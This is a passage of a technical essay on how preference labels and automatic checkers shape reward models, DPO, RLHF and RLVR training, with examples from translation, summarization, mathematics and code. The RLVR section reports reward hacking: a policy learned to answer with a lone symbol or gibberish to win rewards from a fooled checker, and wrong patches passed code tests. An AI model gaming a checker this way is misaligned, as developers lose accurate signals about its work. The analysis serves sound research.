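Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) make the general version of this argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They assume that a reward model generally can't represent people's true reward exactly. Training therefore finds the best approximation for the training texts, which the starting model wrote. As reinforcement learning moves the policy away from the starting model, the best approximation for its new outputs usually changes. Even unlimited labels on the old texts would only give a more exact estimate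 of the old approximation. They propose to correct for this with importance weighting, which gives more weight to old pairs of texts that the current policy is likely to write.

DPO can fail in the same way. Gopalan and colleagues constructed a case with only three possible answers, whose true rewards are 2, 3 and 1, so the second is best. The starting model gives each answer a probability of one third, so coverage is perfectly even, and the labels follow Bradley–Terry exactly. But the policy has only one adjustable parameter. Raising it makes the first answer more probable and the second less probable and, for small changes, leaves the third unchanged.

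Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between the first answer and the third. The labels put the first answer 1 point ahead, and the policy can fit this only by raising the first answer's probability, which lowers the second's. The implicit rewards are then about 1, −1 and 0. DPO has ranked the second answer last although it is the best, and the policy's average true reward is lower than before training. If most of the comparisons had been between the first two answers, the policy would have moved towards the best one.

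A real language model has billions of adjustable numbers, so it is much less constrained than this. But it also has vastly more possible outputs to score, and Gopalan and colleagues argue that it too will typically be unable to match the true reward exactly. Their theorem doesn't estimate how large the gap is, which has to be determined empirically.

Bradley–Terry itself may also be wrong about labelers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) contains a neat example, which I'll restate with numbers.

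Labelers prefer answer E to F 52.5% of the time, E to G 52.5% of the time, and F to G 62.2% of the time. E wins both its comparisons, so it should rank first. But no set of three scores can produce these percentages, and if all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives F 0.33, E 0.27 and G 0. F scores higher than E because it beats G by a wider margin. Without the comparisons between E and G, the scores become 0.6 for E and 0.5 for F, which is the right order.

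Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) proved in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that this pattern is general. When both outputs in each pair come from the same source, the best-fitting reward reproduces every output's average win rate against that source. If Bradley–Terry can't describe the labelers' preferences exactly, a different source with the same range of outputs will lead to a different reward, even with unlimited data and a network that can represent any score.

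### Coverage, and why offline DPO needs more of it

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) measure coverage by dividing each output's probability under the policy by its probability under the source of the judged texts, then taking the largest ratio. If an answer makes up 1% of the judged texts and 50% of the policy's outputs, its ratio is 50. A reward error confined to that answer would count 50 times as much after training as it did in the data.

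Two coverage requirements can be compared under the assumption that the starting model wrote the judged texts. Global coverage limits the ratio of a policy's probability for an output to the starting model's, and it does so for every possible policy. In effect, the starting model must give a reasonable probability to every possible output. Local coverage limits the ratio only for policies within some KL distance of the starting model. Offline DPO needs global coverage to guarantee a good policy, while local coverage is enough for online RLHF.

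The difference comes from where each method applies its KL penalty. RLHF samples outputs from the current policy and penalises drift on those samples. The DPO loss is computed only on outputs in the dataset, so probability can move to other outputs without a penalty.

Suppose the starting model writes each of two answers about half the time and a third about once in a billion samples. Labelers compare the first two and find them equally good. DPO could leave the policy as it is, or cut both answers to 45% and give the remaining 10% to the third. With β at 0.1, the two judged answers then have implicit rewards of about −0.01 each. The gap between them is still zero, so the DPO loss is the same in both cases. The third answer, which no labeler has judged, now has an implicit reward of about 1.8.

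In Song and colleagues' proof, the starting model never writes the third answer, which makes the KL penalty infinite. Real language models give every output some probability, so the penalty would be finite. Gopalan and colleagues also object that it's unclear whether DPO training would ever arrive at such a policy. In the example above, other policies have the same loss, so the result would depend on the optimiser and the network.

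The guarantee for RLHF also has a weak point. It requires the learned reward to stay between −R′ and R′, which keeps the policy's KL distance from the starting model below 2R′/β. Without this bound, a reward model could cause the same failure by giving the third answer an enormous score. Developers usually clip or normalise rewards, so the assumption is reasonable, but the KL limit can be very loose. With R′ = 5 and β = 0.1, the limit is 100. The models Song and colleagues trained in the experiment below had KL distances between 27 and 69.

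In an experiment by Song and colleagues, samples from the policy improved training even though nobody had labeled them. The experiment added a KL penalty on fresh samples from the policy to ordinary DPO. On a Reddit summarization task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the KL distance fell from 69 to 49.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* seems more pessimistic about unseen outputs. One of its theorems states that if an output can't appear in the data, a DPO training step leaves its probability unchanged, however good the output is. This can only be true of a model that handles each output separately. Networks share their weights across outputs, and Song and colleagues give an example with three answers in which the second answer's features are halfway between those of the first and third.

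Suppose the starting model gives each of these answers a third of the probability, and labelers compare only the first two and prefer the second by 1 point. With β at 1, a policy that is linear in the features learns to favour whatever the second answer has more of than the first, and the third has even more of it. The probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%, so both judged answers are now less likely and the unjudged one is twice as likely. Developers would want this result if the third answer really is the best, but the linear reward came to overrate 400-word answers in the same way, and the labels can't be used to tell the two cases apart.

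*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) challenges the idea that coverage explains the gap between online and offline training. It proves that if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of rewards, and training finds the exact optimum, then RLHF and DPO have the same solutions whatever the coverage. Sampling from the policy can't create information about what labelers want. This result conflicts less with Song and colleagues' than it first appears to, because they give RLHF a bounded reward and DPO an unbounded one, so their two methods can't express the same set of rewards.

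The equivalence did not hold in the paper's own experiments. With the same preference data and loss, online DPO beat offline DPO by about 6 points on summarization. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* suggests that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn the simpler task from fewer labels. If that's right, online training makes better use of the existing labels without adding new ones.

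### When a rule sets the label

All of this assumes that somebody judged the pairs. Suppose instead that, for every prompt, developers mark an output from source p as chosen and one from source q as rejected, without anyone judging the pair. The derivation below follows *RLVF* (2024), which trains models on written feedback using pairs of this kind.

Write p(y) and q(y) for the probability that each source writes y in answer to the prompt. Given two outputs, y and y′, what is the chance that y carries the "chosen" label? Either p wrote y and q wrote y′, which has probability p(y)q(y′), or it was the other way round, which has probability p(y′)q(y). So

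P(y is chosen) = p(y)q(y′) / [p(y)q(y′) + p(y′)q(y)]

Dividing the top and bottom by p(y)q(y′) gives

P(y is chosen) = sigmoid( log [p(y) / q(y)] − log [p(y′) / q(y′)] )

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with a reward of

r(y) = log [p(y) / q(y)] + a constant for the prompt

The reward measures how much more likely p is than q to have written the text, and its derivation doesn't involve quality. Because the labels fit Bradley–Terry perfectly, the usual checks won't reveal this. The reward model can predict held-out labels as well as any model could, since those labels also record authorship. *RLVF* confirmed the formula in a simulation with 100 possible outputs and 100 million pairs, in which the fitted reward matched the log ratio exactly.

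Putting this reward into DPO's solution gives a policy proportional to

starting model(y) × [p(y) / q(y)]^(1/β)

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* reaches the same formula without assuming Bradley–Terry, though it assumes that the chosen and rejected texts are independent. If q is the starting model and β is 1, the q terms cancel and the policy becomes p, so training on the labels amounts to imitating the chosen source. A smaller β exaggerates the differences between p and q.

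Suppose source p uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and is right 70% of the time, while source q uses them in 20% and is right 50% of the time. If bullets and correctness are independent within each source, the log ratio is the sum of a term for each. Using bullets raises it by log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = 2.77, and being right raises it by log(0.7/0.5) − log(0.3/0.5) = 0.85.

| Answer | Learned reward |
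|---|---|
| Right, with bullets | 1.72 |
| Wrong, with bullets | 0.88 |
| Right, plain | −1.05 |
| Wrong, plain | −1.90 |

A wrong answer with bullets outscores a right answer without them by 1.93 points, so the reward model predicts that the wrong answer would win 87% of the time.

A second labeler, given the same texts, ignores formatting, picks the right answer 90% of the time when only one is right, and chooses at random when both or neither is right. These choices also fit Bradley–Terry. Correctness is now worth 2.20 points and bullets are worth nothing, so the wrong bulleted answer would win 10% of the time. Only the labeler differs between the two datasets. The authors are the same, and p still uses four times as many bullets as q.

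The assigned labels contain some information about correctness. When exactly one answer in a pair is right, the rule picks it 70% of the time. If q is the starting model and β is 0.5, the ideal policy uses bullets in 98% of its answers, up from 20%, and is right in 84%, up from 50%. That calculation assumes that the policy can become more accurate as easily as it can change its formatting. This is rarely true, since a policy can add bullets to all of its answers without being able to tell which ones are right.

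### When authorship still tracks quality

Whether a feature's reward is positive or negative depends on which source has more of that feature. In the example, correctness earns a positive reward because p is right more often. If p were right only 45% of the time, being right would lower the reward by 0.20 points. So assigned labels reward the features that matter if the chosen source is better on them, and they do little harm if the sources are otherwise alike.

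For the log ratio to match quality exactly, p has to be proportional to q × exp(k × quality) for some positive k, which means p is q adjusted to give better outputs higher probability. The ideal policy in RLHF has the same form, so a model before and after successful reward training would make a good pair of sources, while two unrelated models almost certainly wouldn't. The sibling models that Geng and colleagues paired by size are somewhere in between, since they probably share many tendencies and differ mostly in ability.

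*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) built an artificial case in which assigned labels work as well as possible. The chosen texts come from the starting model, and the rejected texts come from a model constructed so that the change from it to the starting model is the same as the change from the starting model to a target policy. Theory predicts that DPO will then learn the target policy, and the results of the synthetic experiments matched that prediction. But constructing the model for the rejected texts requires the target policy, and a developer who already had that policy wouldn't need to train one.

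Reference answers are a harder case, because people or much stronger models often write them, while the policy writes the rejected texts. Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse-RLignment*, studied how to learn a reward from such demonstrations. An optimal classifier for distinguishing demonstrations from the model's own samples gives a text a probability of p(y) / [p(y) + q(y)] of being a demonstration, so the log-odds are again log [p(y) / q(y)]. Sun and van der Schaar warn that a reward trained this way may pick up differences between the two sources that are unrelated to quality, and they recommend taking both texts from the same model family.

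The policy also changes during training, which creates a problem if developers keep drawing rejected texts from it. Suppose the reference answers are right 70% of the time and the policy has improved to 90%. Being right now lowers an answer's log ratio by 1.35, because a right answer is now evidence that the policy wrote it. Methods such as SPIN, which repeatedly train a model to prefer reference answers to its own, would face this problem if the model became better than its references.

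Another remedy is to add comparisons within one source, where authorship can't explain the label. *CoRe* (2026) does this for models that generate video. A reward model trained only to prefer real videos to generated ones can succeed by spotting artifacts that viewers wouldn't notice or mind. *CoRe* also trains the reward model to rank good real videos above real videos labeled low-quality, for instance because the motion is unstable. These extra comparisons have half the weight of the others. Being real is then no longer enough for a high score, but the method requires some quality labels.

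### Comparing two outputs instead of scoring one

Munos and colleagues argue that much of the dependence on who wrote the outputs comes from giving each output a single score, which implicitly compares it with all the other texts in the training data. They propose a preference model, which takes a prompt and two outputs and returns the probability that a person would prefer the first. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, its best prediction for any pair in the data is the share of people who prefer the first output, regardless of how often the pair appears or who wrote it.

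A preference model's advantage is clearest when no set of scores can fit the preferences. In one of the paper's examples, three people each rank answers A, B and C consistently, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If nearly every pair in the data includes B, a Bradley–Terry reward predicts that A would beat C 80% of the time, when the true figure is 33%. A preference model can represent all three results exactly.

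Munos and colleagues expect this to help most when developers alternate between collecting labels and training the policy. A reward model has to be relearned as the policy's text changes, whereas a preference model can build on what it has learned. They trained policies against a preference model on a summarization task, and the best one beat an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time, as judged by PaLM 2. They say the comparison isn't a fair test of the two approaches, because the underlying models may have differed in quality.

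They claim that preference models depend less on authorship, but acknowledge that some dependence remains when data is limited or the network is imperfect. The theoretical result also covers only outputs that can appear in the data. A preference model trained on answers of 100 and 150 words still has to extrapolate to answers of 400 words, and it could make the same mistake as the linear reward.

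With assigned labels, a preference model loses its advantage over a single score, because a single score can exactly reproduce the best prediction for a pair. That prediction is p(y)q(y′) / [p(y)q(y′) + p(y′)q(y)], which by definition depends on both authors. Trained on the bullets example, a preference model would also give the wrong bulleted answer an 87% chance of beating the right plain one.

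## How often an unseen output would have earned the label it was given

An assigned label is a guess about which of two texts a labeler would prefer, and showing people both texts is the obvious way to check it. Machine translation is a good field for this because professionals have written reference translations for many public test sets, and the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) runs a yearly competition in which people grade references and machine output together. This section counts a label as wrong if labelers who read both texts would usually prefer the one marked as worse.

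### Human references against machine translations

Xu, Sharaf and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement in *Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They wanted preference pairs for training a translation model, ALMA-13B, and doubted that the human reference should automatically be labeled the preferred translation. For each direction between English and five other languages, they had ALMA-13B and GPT-4 translate 2,009 sentences from the FLORES-200 dataset. Two reference-free networks, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, then scored the translations and the references by predicting human quality ratings from the source sentence and the translation alone.

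The table gives the share of sentences on which the model's translation outscored the reference, averaged over the five languages.

| Translation | Scored by KIWI-XXL | Scored by XCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B, into English | 73% | 60% |
| GPT-4, into English | 79% | 54% |
| ALMA-13B, out of English | 42% | 35% |
| GPT-4, out of English | 49% | 38% |

If these scores are right, a rule that always marks the reference as better would be wrong for more than half of sentences translated into English and for a third to a half of those translated from English. But no person compared a reference with a model's translation here. For GPT-4 into English, the two scorers' figures differ by 25 percentage points, so on at least a quarter of the sentences one scorer put GPT-4 ahead and the other didn't. One of them must be wrong on each of those sentences, and both could be wrong on sentences where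 they agree. Such shared errors may well be common, because both scorers belong to the COMET family.

The difference between the two directions probably comes largely from how FLORES-200 was made. Its sentences were written in English and then translated into the other languages, so in the "into English" rows the reference is the original sentence and the "source" is a translation of it. Xu and colleagues give "It is Martelly's fifth CEP in four years" as an example of a bad reference. The Chinese source identifies the CEP as Haiti's Provisional Electoral Council, and GPT-4 kept this in its translation. The Chinese translator had presumably added the full name for Chinese readers, and the English original then scored lower for leaving it out.

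Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, had one linguist per language pair rate five systems' translations of 200 sentences, from English into German and from Chinese into English. They checked how often the translation each scorer put top was one the linguist had also put top. The average of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, which Xu and colleagues used to label their training pairs, did this 45.5% of the time for German and 46.6% for Chinese. Because the linguists often gave several translations the same top rating, picking a system at random would have succeeded about 26% of the time for German and 39% for Chinese, going by the linguists' counts of top ratings. The scorers therefore added little on the Chinese sentences.

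Newer translations are even harder to tell apart. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) compared KIWI-XXL's scores with human ratings of the 2025 competition's entries, using a rank correlation on which 0 is a random order and 100 a perfect one. KIWI-XXL scored 5.2 for English to Chinese and 8.6 for English to Russian. Gemini 3.5 Flash, which compared the same translations two at a time, scored 23.1 and 30.8.

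Xu and colleagues' human evaluation measured the effect of training on the new pairs, not how often the labels were right. Four bilingual speakers rated ALMA-13B's translations of 400 Chinese sentences before and after training, and the average rose from 4.86 to 5.16 out of 6. The labels were evidently good enough to train on, but less reliable for comparing the trained model with other systems. Xu and colleagues' scorers rated it about level with GPT-4 on Chinese to English, while Agrawal and colleagues' linguist gave it 66 out of 100 and GPT-4 79 on a later test set.

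### What people say about references

The 2025 competition supplies the missing human judgements. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports rankings for 15 language pairs that included a professional human translation among the entries. For most pairs, annotators marked the errors in each passage, then scored it from 0 to 100. All the source texts were originally written in the source language, which avoids the problem with FLORES-200.

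The human translation reached the top group in only six of the 15 language pairs. In the other nine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher average score than the human translation. The table shows five of the pairs and includes IRB-MT, an entry built on a much smaller model with 12 billion parameters.

| Direction | Human reference | Gemini 2.5 Pro | IRB-MT |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 20.7 |
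| English to Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 32.4 |
| English to Chinese | 82.1 | 83.8 | 76.5 |
| Czech to German | 82.8 | 90.7 | 71.7 |
| English to Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 65.4 |

The error rate of the rule "the reference beats the policy's sample" therefore depends on the policy and the language pair. For a policy like IRB-MT translating into Icelandic, the rule would almost never be wrong. For one like Gemini translating Czech into German, it would probably be wrong more often than right, and training on those labels would teach the model to prefer worse translations.

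These averages don't show how often the reference loses on individual passages. A reference can lead on average because the machine occasionally fails badly, even if the two are about level on the other passages.

Kocmi and colleagues add that the agencies' translations may contain errors, and that low scores could partly reflect annotators' tastes in style and wording. Russian is a good test of this because the human translation did worst there relative to the machines. Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026), in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, had English–Russian translations from the 2024 competition judged again. Their 13 professional translators found about seven times as many errors as the competition's annotators did. They spent a median of 6.3 minutes on each passage from each system, compared with a reported 34 seconds for the annotators.

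On overall scores, the human reference rose from third of eight in the competition's data to a near tie for first in the experts' (83.94, against 83.87 for the best machine), although the texts were the same. Counting each major error in the same annotations as five minor ones moved the reference the other way, from first to third. Popov and colleagues' explanation is that the best machines may now be more accurate than the human translator but still read less naturally. If so, the "correct" label for many pairs depends on whether the labeler was told to prioritize accuracy or naturalness. The 2025 annotators for Russian took about 68 seconds per passage, so slower judges might have scored that year's reference higher too.

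Human translators did better in 2026. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) recomputed the results from the published scores, and human translations written from scratch came first of 44 entries. Machine translations that people had corrected came second or eighth, depending on whether one averages by document or by passage. I would not conclude that references have regained their old standing, because human entries appeared in only six of the 16 language pairs examined, and humans had already won three of those six, into Estonian, Icelandic and Japanese, in 2025.

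The 2026 results are more useful as evidence about model judges. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) used a language model to rank the same competition's entries without references. The corrected machine output had the best average rank, 1.3, while the human translations from scratch averaged 13.3. The paper suggested that the judge might have been rewarding polish, or penalising the freer choices that people make when they don't start from a machine's draft. It left the question to the human evaluation, which then ranked the from-scratch translations first, so the second explanation now looks more likely. If KIWI-XXL and XCOMET have the same bias, Xu and colleagues' audit overstated how often references lose.

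A reference may no longer be a human text. WMT (2026) told entrants to its automated evaluation task that any references would be machine output that people had corrected or that software had selected and reviewed. Kanojia and colleagues built one such set by using reference-free scorers to choose among the outputs of seven models. When the process picked a translation by GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, human annotators rated the reference within about two points of the six strongest entries. When it picked one from a smaller open model, they rated the reference 14 to 17 points below all six. In that second group, marking the reference as better than a strong policy's sample would usually reward the worse text.

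### References against model summaries

*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), by Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using the short summaries that posters had written themselves as references. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the references 61% of the time. They preferred those of a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the references, 43% of the time. Labeling the reference as better would therefore have been wrong about two times in five for the imitator and three in five for the model trained on feedback, for which accurate labels mattered most.

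Length accounts for some of this, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

A Reddit user's one-line summary of their own post is easy to beat, though. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (2023), argued that poor references in the standard news datasets had made people look worse at the task than they are. They paid freelance writers for new summaries, and annotators rated these about level with the best language model's. The references in both projects were human-written, so to estimate the error rate, one needs to know who wrote the chosen text and what they were trying to do, not just that a person wrote it.

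### Labels that survive a change to the text

A label carried over to an altered text stays correct only if the change preserves the preference. *MuRating* assumes that translation preserves most preferences. Suppose translation moves each text's true score up or down at random, typically by half a point. Pairs whose scores were 3 points apart will almost never change order, but about 8% of pairs 1 point apart will, as will about 36% of pairs a quarter of a point apart. Paraphrasing and light editing should affect labels in the same way, with smaller or larger shifts in score.

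Counting flipped labels overstates the effect of translation, because labelers also disagree about text that hasn't changed. If labelers prefer A 73% of the time on a given pair, two of them judging it independently will disagree 39% of the time. If translation exactly reverses the preference for one such pair in ten, disagreement between the old and new labels on the translated pairs rises only to about 42%. A finding that "42% of labels flipped" would therefore reflect ordinary disagreement almost entirely, so a study also needs to have the untranslated pairs judged a second time. The baseline also varies widely between groups of annotators. In the 2025 competition, different annotators' scores for the same passages had a correlation of 0.23 for English to Chinese and 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic.

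Real translation damage isn't always this mild. Serbian can be written in Cyrillic or Latin letters, and when the 2025 competition asked for Cyrillic, some systems used Latin. Kocmi and colleagues describe annotators marking every word of such passages as an error and giving scores from 10 to 90. A translator that always used the Latin alphabet would harm both texts in a pair, but Gemma-3-12B wrote about 22% of its words in the wrong alphabet. If one answer came out mostly in Latin and the other mostly in Cyrillic, a Serbian reader's preference could depend on a difference that didn't exist in the English pair.

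When Kanojia and colleagues used two automatic scorers to choose the best of many candidate translations, 54 of the 198 documents meant to be in Kazakh came out in another language, nearly always fluent Russian. The scorers had rated these above correct Kazakh. Developers who use such a scorer to filter out bad translations could therefore keep a preference pair that its intended readers can't use and discard one that they can.

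### Rewriting an answer to meet a complaint

In some methods, a model rewrites an answer to address a user's complaint, and the developers mark the rewrite as chosen and the original as rejected, much as in *RLVF*. The complaint is evidence against the original, but the user never sees the rewrite. The developers are therefore assuming that the model fixed the problem without creating others.

Automatic correction can make a translation worse, as Kanojia and colleagues found using complaints from scorers rather than users. They gave GPT-5.5 a translation, two alternatives and the scorers' ratings, and asked it to correct the translation where needed. It rewrote 99.5% of the documents. In a second version, they also listed the passages that a scorer had flagged as errors, and GPT-5.5 rewrote 99.9%. Both sets of corrected translations preserved less of the tracked content than the uncorrected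 text did, and the set made with flagged passages did slightly worse. The researchers attributed that difference to the flags, since flagging a correct number can lead the model to change it.

A third prompt named the required language, warned about the language most easily confused with it, and asked for as few changes as possible. This prompt removed almost all the wrong-language text and preserved content better than the original prompt had. But GPT-5.5 still changed more than 98% of the documents, and on average the main scorer rated the texts lower after correction than before. Some of that drop comes from replacing fluent text in the wrong language, which the scorer had overrated. There was no human comparison of the texts before and after correction.

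Labeling a rewrite as preferred to the original answer seems safest when the user's complaint is specific and someone can check it. If a user says an answer is in the wrong language, a developer can confirm that the rewrite is in the right one. But if the user says an answer feels unhelpful, the rewrite may differ from it in dozens of ways, and the label implies that the user wanted all of them. Showing the rewrite to the same user would replace the assigned label with the user's own judgment, but it would require asking a second question.

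### What wrong labels do to the learned reward

Suppose labelers prefer A to B with probability p, and a fraction e of the labels get reversed at random. A label then favours A if it was for A and survived, or was for B and got reversed:

observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

With p at 90% and e at 0.2, A wins 74% of the time in the data. The Bradley–Terry gap, log [p / (1 − p)], therefore falls from 2.20 points to 1.05. An error rate of 0.2 is realistic, given that Geng and colleagues' rule of favouring the larger model agreed with an AI judge on 80.5% of pairs. The table gives the same figures for other pairs, with e still at 0.2.

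| True preference | True gap | Observed preference | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 56% | 0.24 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 65% | 0.62 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 74% | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 79% | 1.35 |

The better text stays ahead in every row, as it would for any e below 0.5. At 0.5 the labels carry no information, and above 0.5 the worse text comes out ahead, which might happen with a strong policy and mediocre references. Below 0.5, random errors mostly raise the cost of labeling, because more labels are needed to detect a preference. For close pairs, the number needed grows by a factor of 1 / (1 − 2e)², which is about 2.8 when e is 0.2.

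Large gaps also shrink proportionally more than small ones, because no observed preference can exceed 1 − e. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats D 90% of the time. With e at 0.2, each observed gap is 1.05, so the scores for A and D should be 2.09 apart. But the observed gap between A and D is only 1.34, so no set of scores fits all three comparisons, even though the labelers followed Bradley–Terry perfectly. Munos and colleagues' result implies that the learned reward then depends on which outputs the dataset paired.

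A developer who knows e can correct for the shrinkage using p = (observed preference − e) / (1 − 2e). By having people judge 400 random pairs, the developer could estimate an error rate near 0.2 to within about 4 percentage points. But the correction assumes that every pair is equally likely to be mislabeled, and most of the errors described above depend on some feature of the text.

Suppose, for example, that readers care only about accuracy and prefer the more accurate of two translations 90% of the time. A model judge supplies the labels and tends to favour literal translations. The labels match the readers' preferences in the half of the pairs where the more accurate translation is also the more literal one, but in the other half 40% of the labels are reversed. The overall error rate is again 20%.

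In the first half, the accurate translation wins 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. In the second half, it wins 58% of the time, a gap of 0.32. The reward model that fits both gaps assigns 1.26 points to accuracy and 0.94 to literalness. Readers don't value literalness, yet the model predicts that they would choose the more literal of two equally accurate translations 72% of the time. If the errors had been random, the model would have assigned 1.05 points to accuracy and none to literalness.

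More labels would only make the estimate of 0.94 more precise. If half of the starting model's translations are literal and β is 0.5, the best policy under this reward produces literal translations 87% of the time, regardless of their accuracy. With random errors, the share would have stayed at half. The same problem arises when a program marks right answers wrong because of their formatting. An audit should therefore record which texts the wrong labels favoured as well as the 20% error rate, since the rate alone doesn't distinguish random errors from systematic ones.

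## Grading samples against an answer written in advance

For mathematics and code, developers often skip preference pairs. The policy answers a question, and a program rewards the sample if its answer matches one stored beforehand. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name from the Tülu 3 recipe. Whoever wrote the stored answer never reads the sample, as was also the case when Lanchantin and colleagues used stored answers to build pairs.

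### From an answer to a reward

A checker, which most papers call a verifier, extracts the sample's final answer, usually from a box where the policy is prompted to put it, and compares it with the reference answer. A rule-based checker puts both expressions in a standard format and tests whether they are equal, sometimes with algebra software. A model-based checker uses a language model to judge whether they mean the same thing. The sample earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

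Most RLVR runs then use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each question and turns their rewards into advantages:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes samples with positive advantages more probable and samples with negative advantages less probable.

One problem in the MATH dataset is to find all possible values of x² + 5x + 6 given that x² − 5x + 6 < 0. The condition factors as (x − 2)(x − 3) < 0, so x lies strictly between 2 and 3, and the expression takes every value strictly between 20 and 30. RM-Bench, a test set for reward models, contains a pair of GPT-4o responses to this problem, labeled by matching each response against the stored answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that the response marked rejected ended in {y ∈ ℝ | 20 < y < 30}, which is correct.

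Suppose the same thing happens in training, with (20, 30) as the stored answer. The policy writes eight samples. Two give the interval, two give the same set in set notation, and four are wrong.

| Final answer | Samples | Advantage if the checker knows both notations | Advantage if it knows only intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 30) | 2 | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| {y : 20 < y < 30} | 2 | +1.00 | −0.58 |
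| Wrong | 4 | −1.00 | −0.58 |

With the second checker, training discourages set notation as much as wrong answers. If all four right answers had used set notation, every reward would have been 0, and the policy would have learned nothing from a problem it solves half the time.

### Where the author's judgement would add little

The best argument for grading against an answer written in advance is that nobody's opinion of the sample matters when correctness is objective. If the stored answer to a sum is 79.637, a sample ending in 79.637 is right whether or not the person who worked out the sum sees it. Asking that person would take time and produce the same label. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's framework, the stored label equals the one any competent labeler would have given.

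The practice also works. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with a rule-based checker, and its average score on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 41.0 to 55.0. The argument is stronger for formal proofs, because the proof checker Lean tests every step. But Lean certifies only the formal statement, which may not match what the problem's author meant, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies.

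For ordinary mathematics, the argument depends on the stored answer being right and the checker recognising a match. It also covers only the final answer, so it does not justify rewarding the reasoning that came before.

### Right answers marked wrong

A false negative is a right answer that the checker rejects. To measure how common these are, Huang, Zeng and colleagues collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics datasets and had GPT-4o decide whether each response matched the stored answer. Two people also judged 1,000 examples and agreed closely with GPT-4o. On responses from a strong reasoning model, three popular rule-based checkers accepted on average only 86% of the right answers, though over 99% of the answers they accepted were right.

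The figure fell to 78% on the hardest of the four datasets, and below 60% on a set of general science questions. It was also lower for stronger models, partly because they solve problems whose answers are more complicated to write down. GPT-4o compared responses with the stored answer, so these figures exclude cases where the stored answer was wrong.

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) had a 7-billion-parameter model write four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems, and kept the 226,000 responses that contained a boxed answer and that a rule-based checker had marked wrong. Two language models re-examined these, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be right. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models' judgment on one. The 38% is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract describes it as a share of all the model's responses, which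 would be under 9%.

The most common reason the checker rejected correct answers was that one answer had words the other lacked, followed by differences in formatting and then notation. It rejected "odd" when the stored answer was "any odd number of participants", and k < −5 when the stored answer was (−∞, −5). Other cases are debatable, because Xu, Li and colleagues also list 85.71 as equivalent to 600/7, and a strict teacher might not accept the rounded value.

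In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote 4,990 stored answers in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, so any rejection was an error and no judge was needed. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two settings of the same library disagreed on half the pairs. For one setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Most of the failures would be easy to fix. These percentages don't estimate error rates in training, because models don't produce all the rewrites equally often.

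Xin also found a false positive, a wrong answer that the checker accepts. One checker allowed a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it rejected every answer that was off by one when the stored number was below 10,000 and accepted every such answer when it was 10,000 or more.

### Wrong answers marked right

Model-based checkers recognise more equivalent answers than rule-based checkers do, but they also accept more wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi summarise measurements that Cai and colleagues (2025) made on the MATH-500 benchmark. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

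Some of these mistakes are easy to provoke. When Huang, Zeng and colleagues submitted an empty symbol, such as a lone opening bracket, as the answer to a mathematics problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B accepted it 30% of the time. They also fine-tuned a small checker, which became more accurate on a fixed test set. But when they used it to train a policy, the rewards it gave rose sharply after about 450 steps while GPT-4o's ratings of the same samples fell, because the policy had learned to answer with a single symbol or a long run of gibberish.

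How easily a checker was misled depended more on the kind of model than on its accuracy. The most easily misled checkers write out some reasoning before giving a verdict, so a misleading answer can affect that reasoning too. A checker that returned only a verdict resisted nearly all the same tricks, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout training.

For code, developers write tests in advance instead of an answer, and those tests can pass wrong code or reject correct code. Rajan (2026), another of the studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey, found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined tasks that its starting model never solved and found that most had a test that rejects correct fixes. Developers who chose tasks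 with a zero pass rate because they seemed difficult would mostly be selecting tasks with faulty tests.

### When the stored answer is wrong

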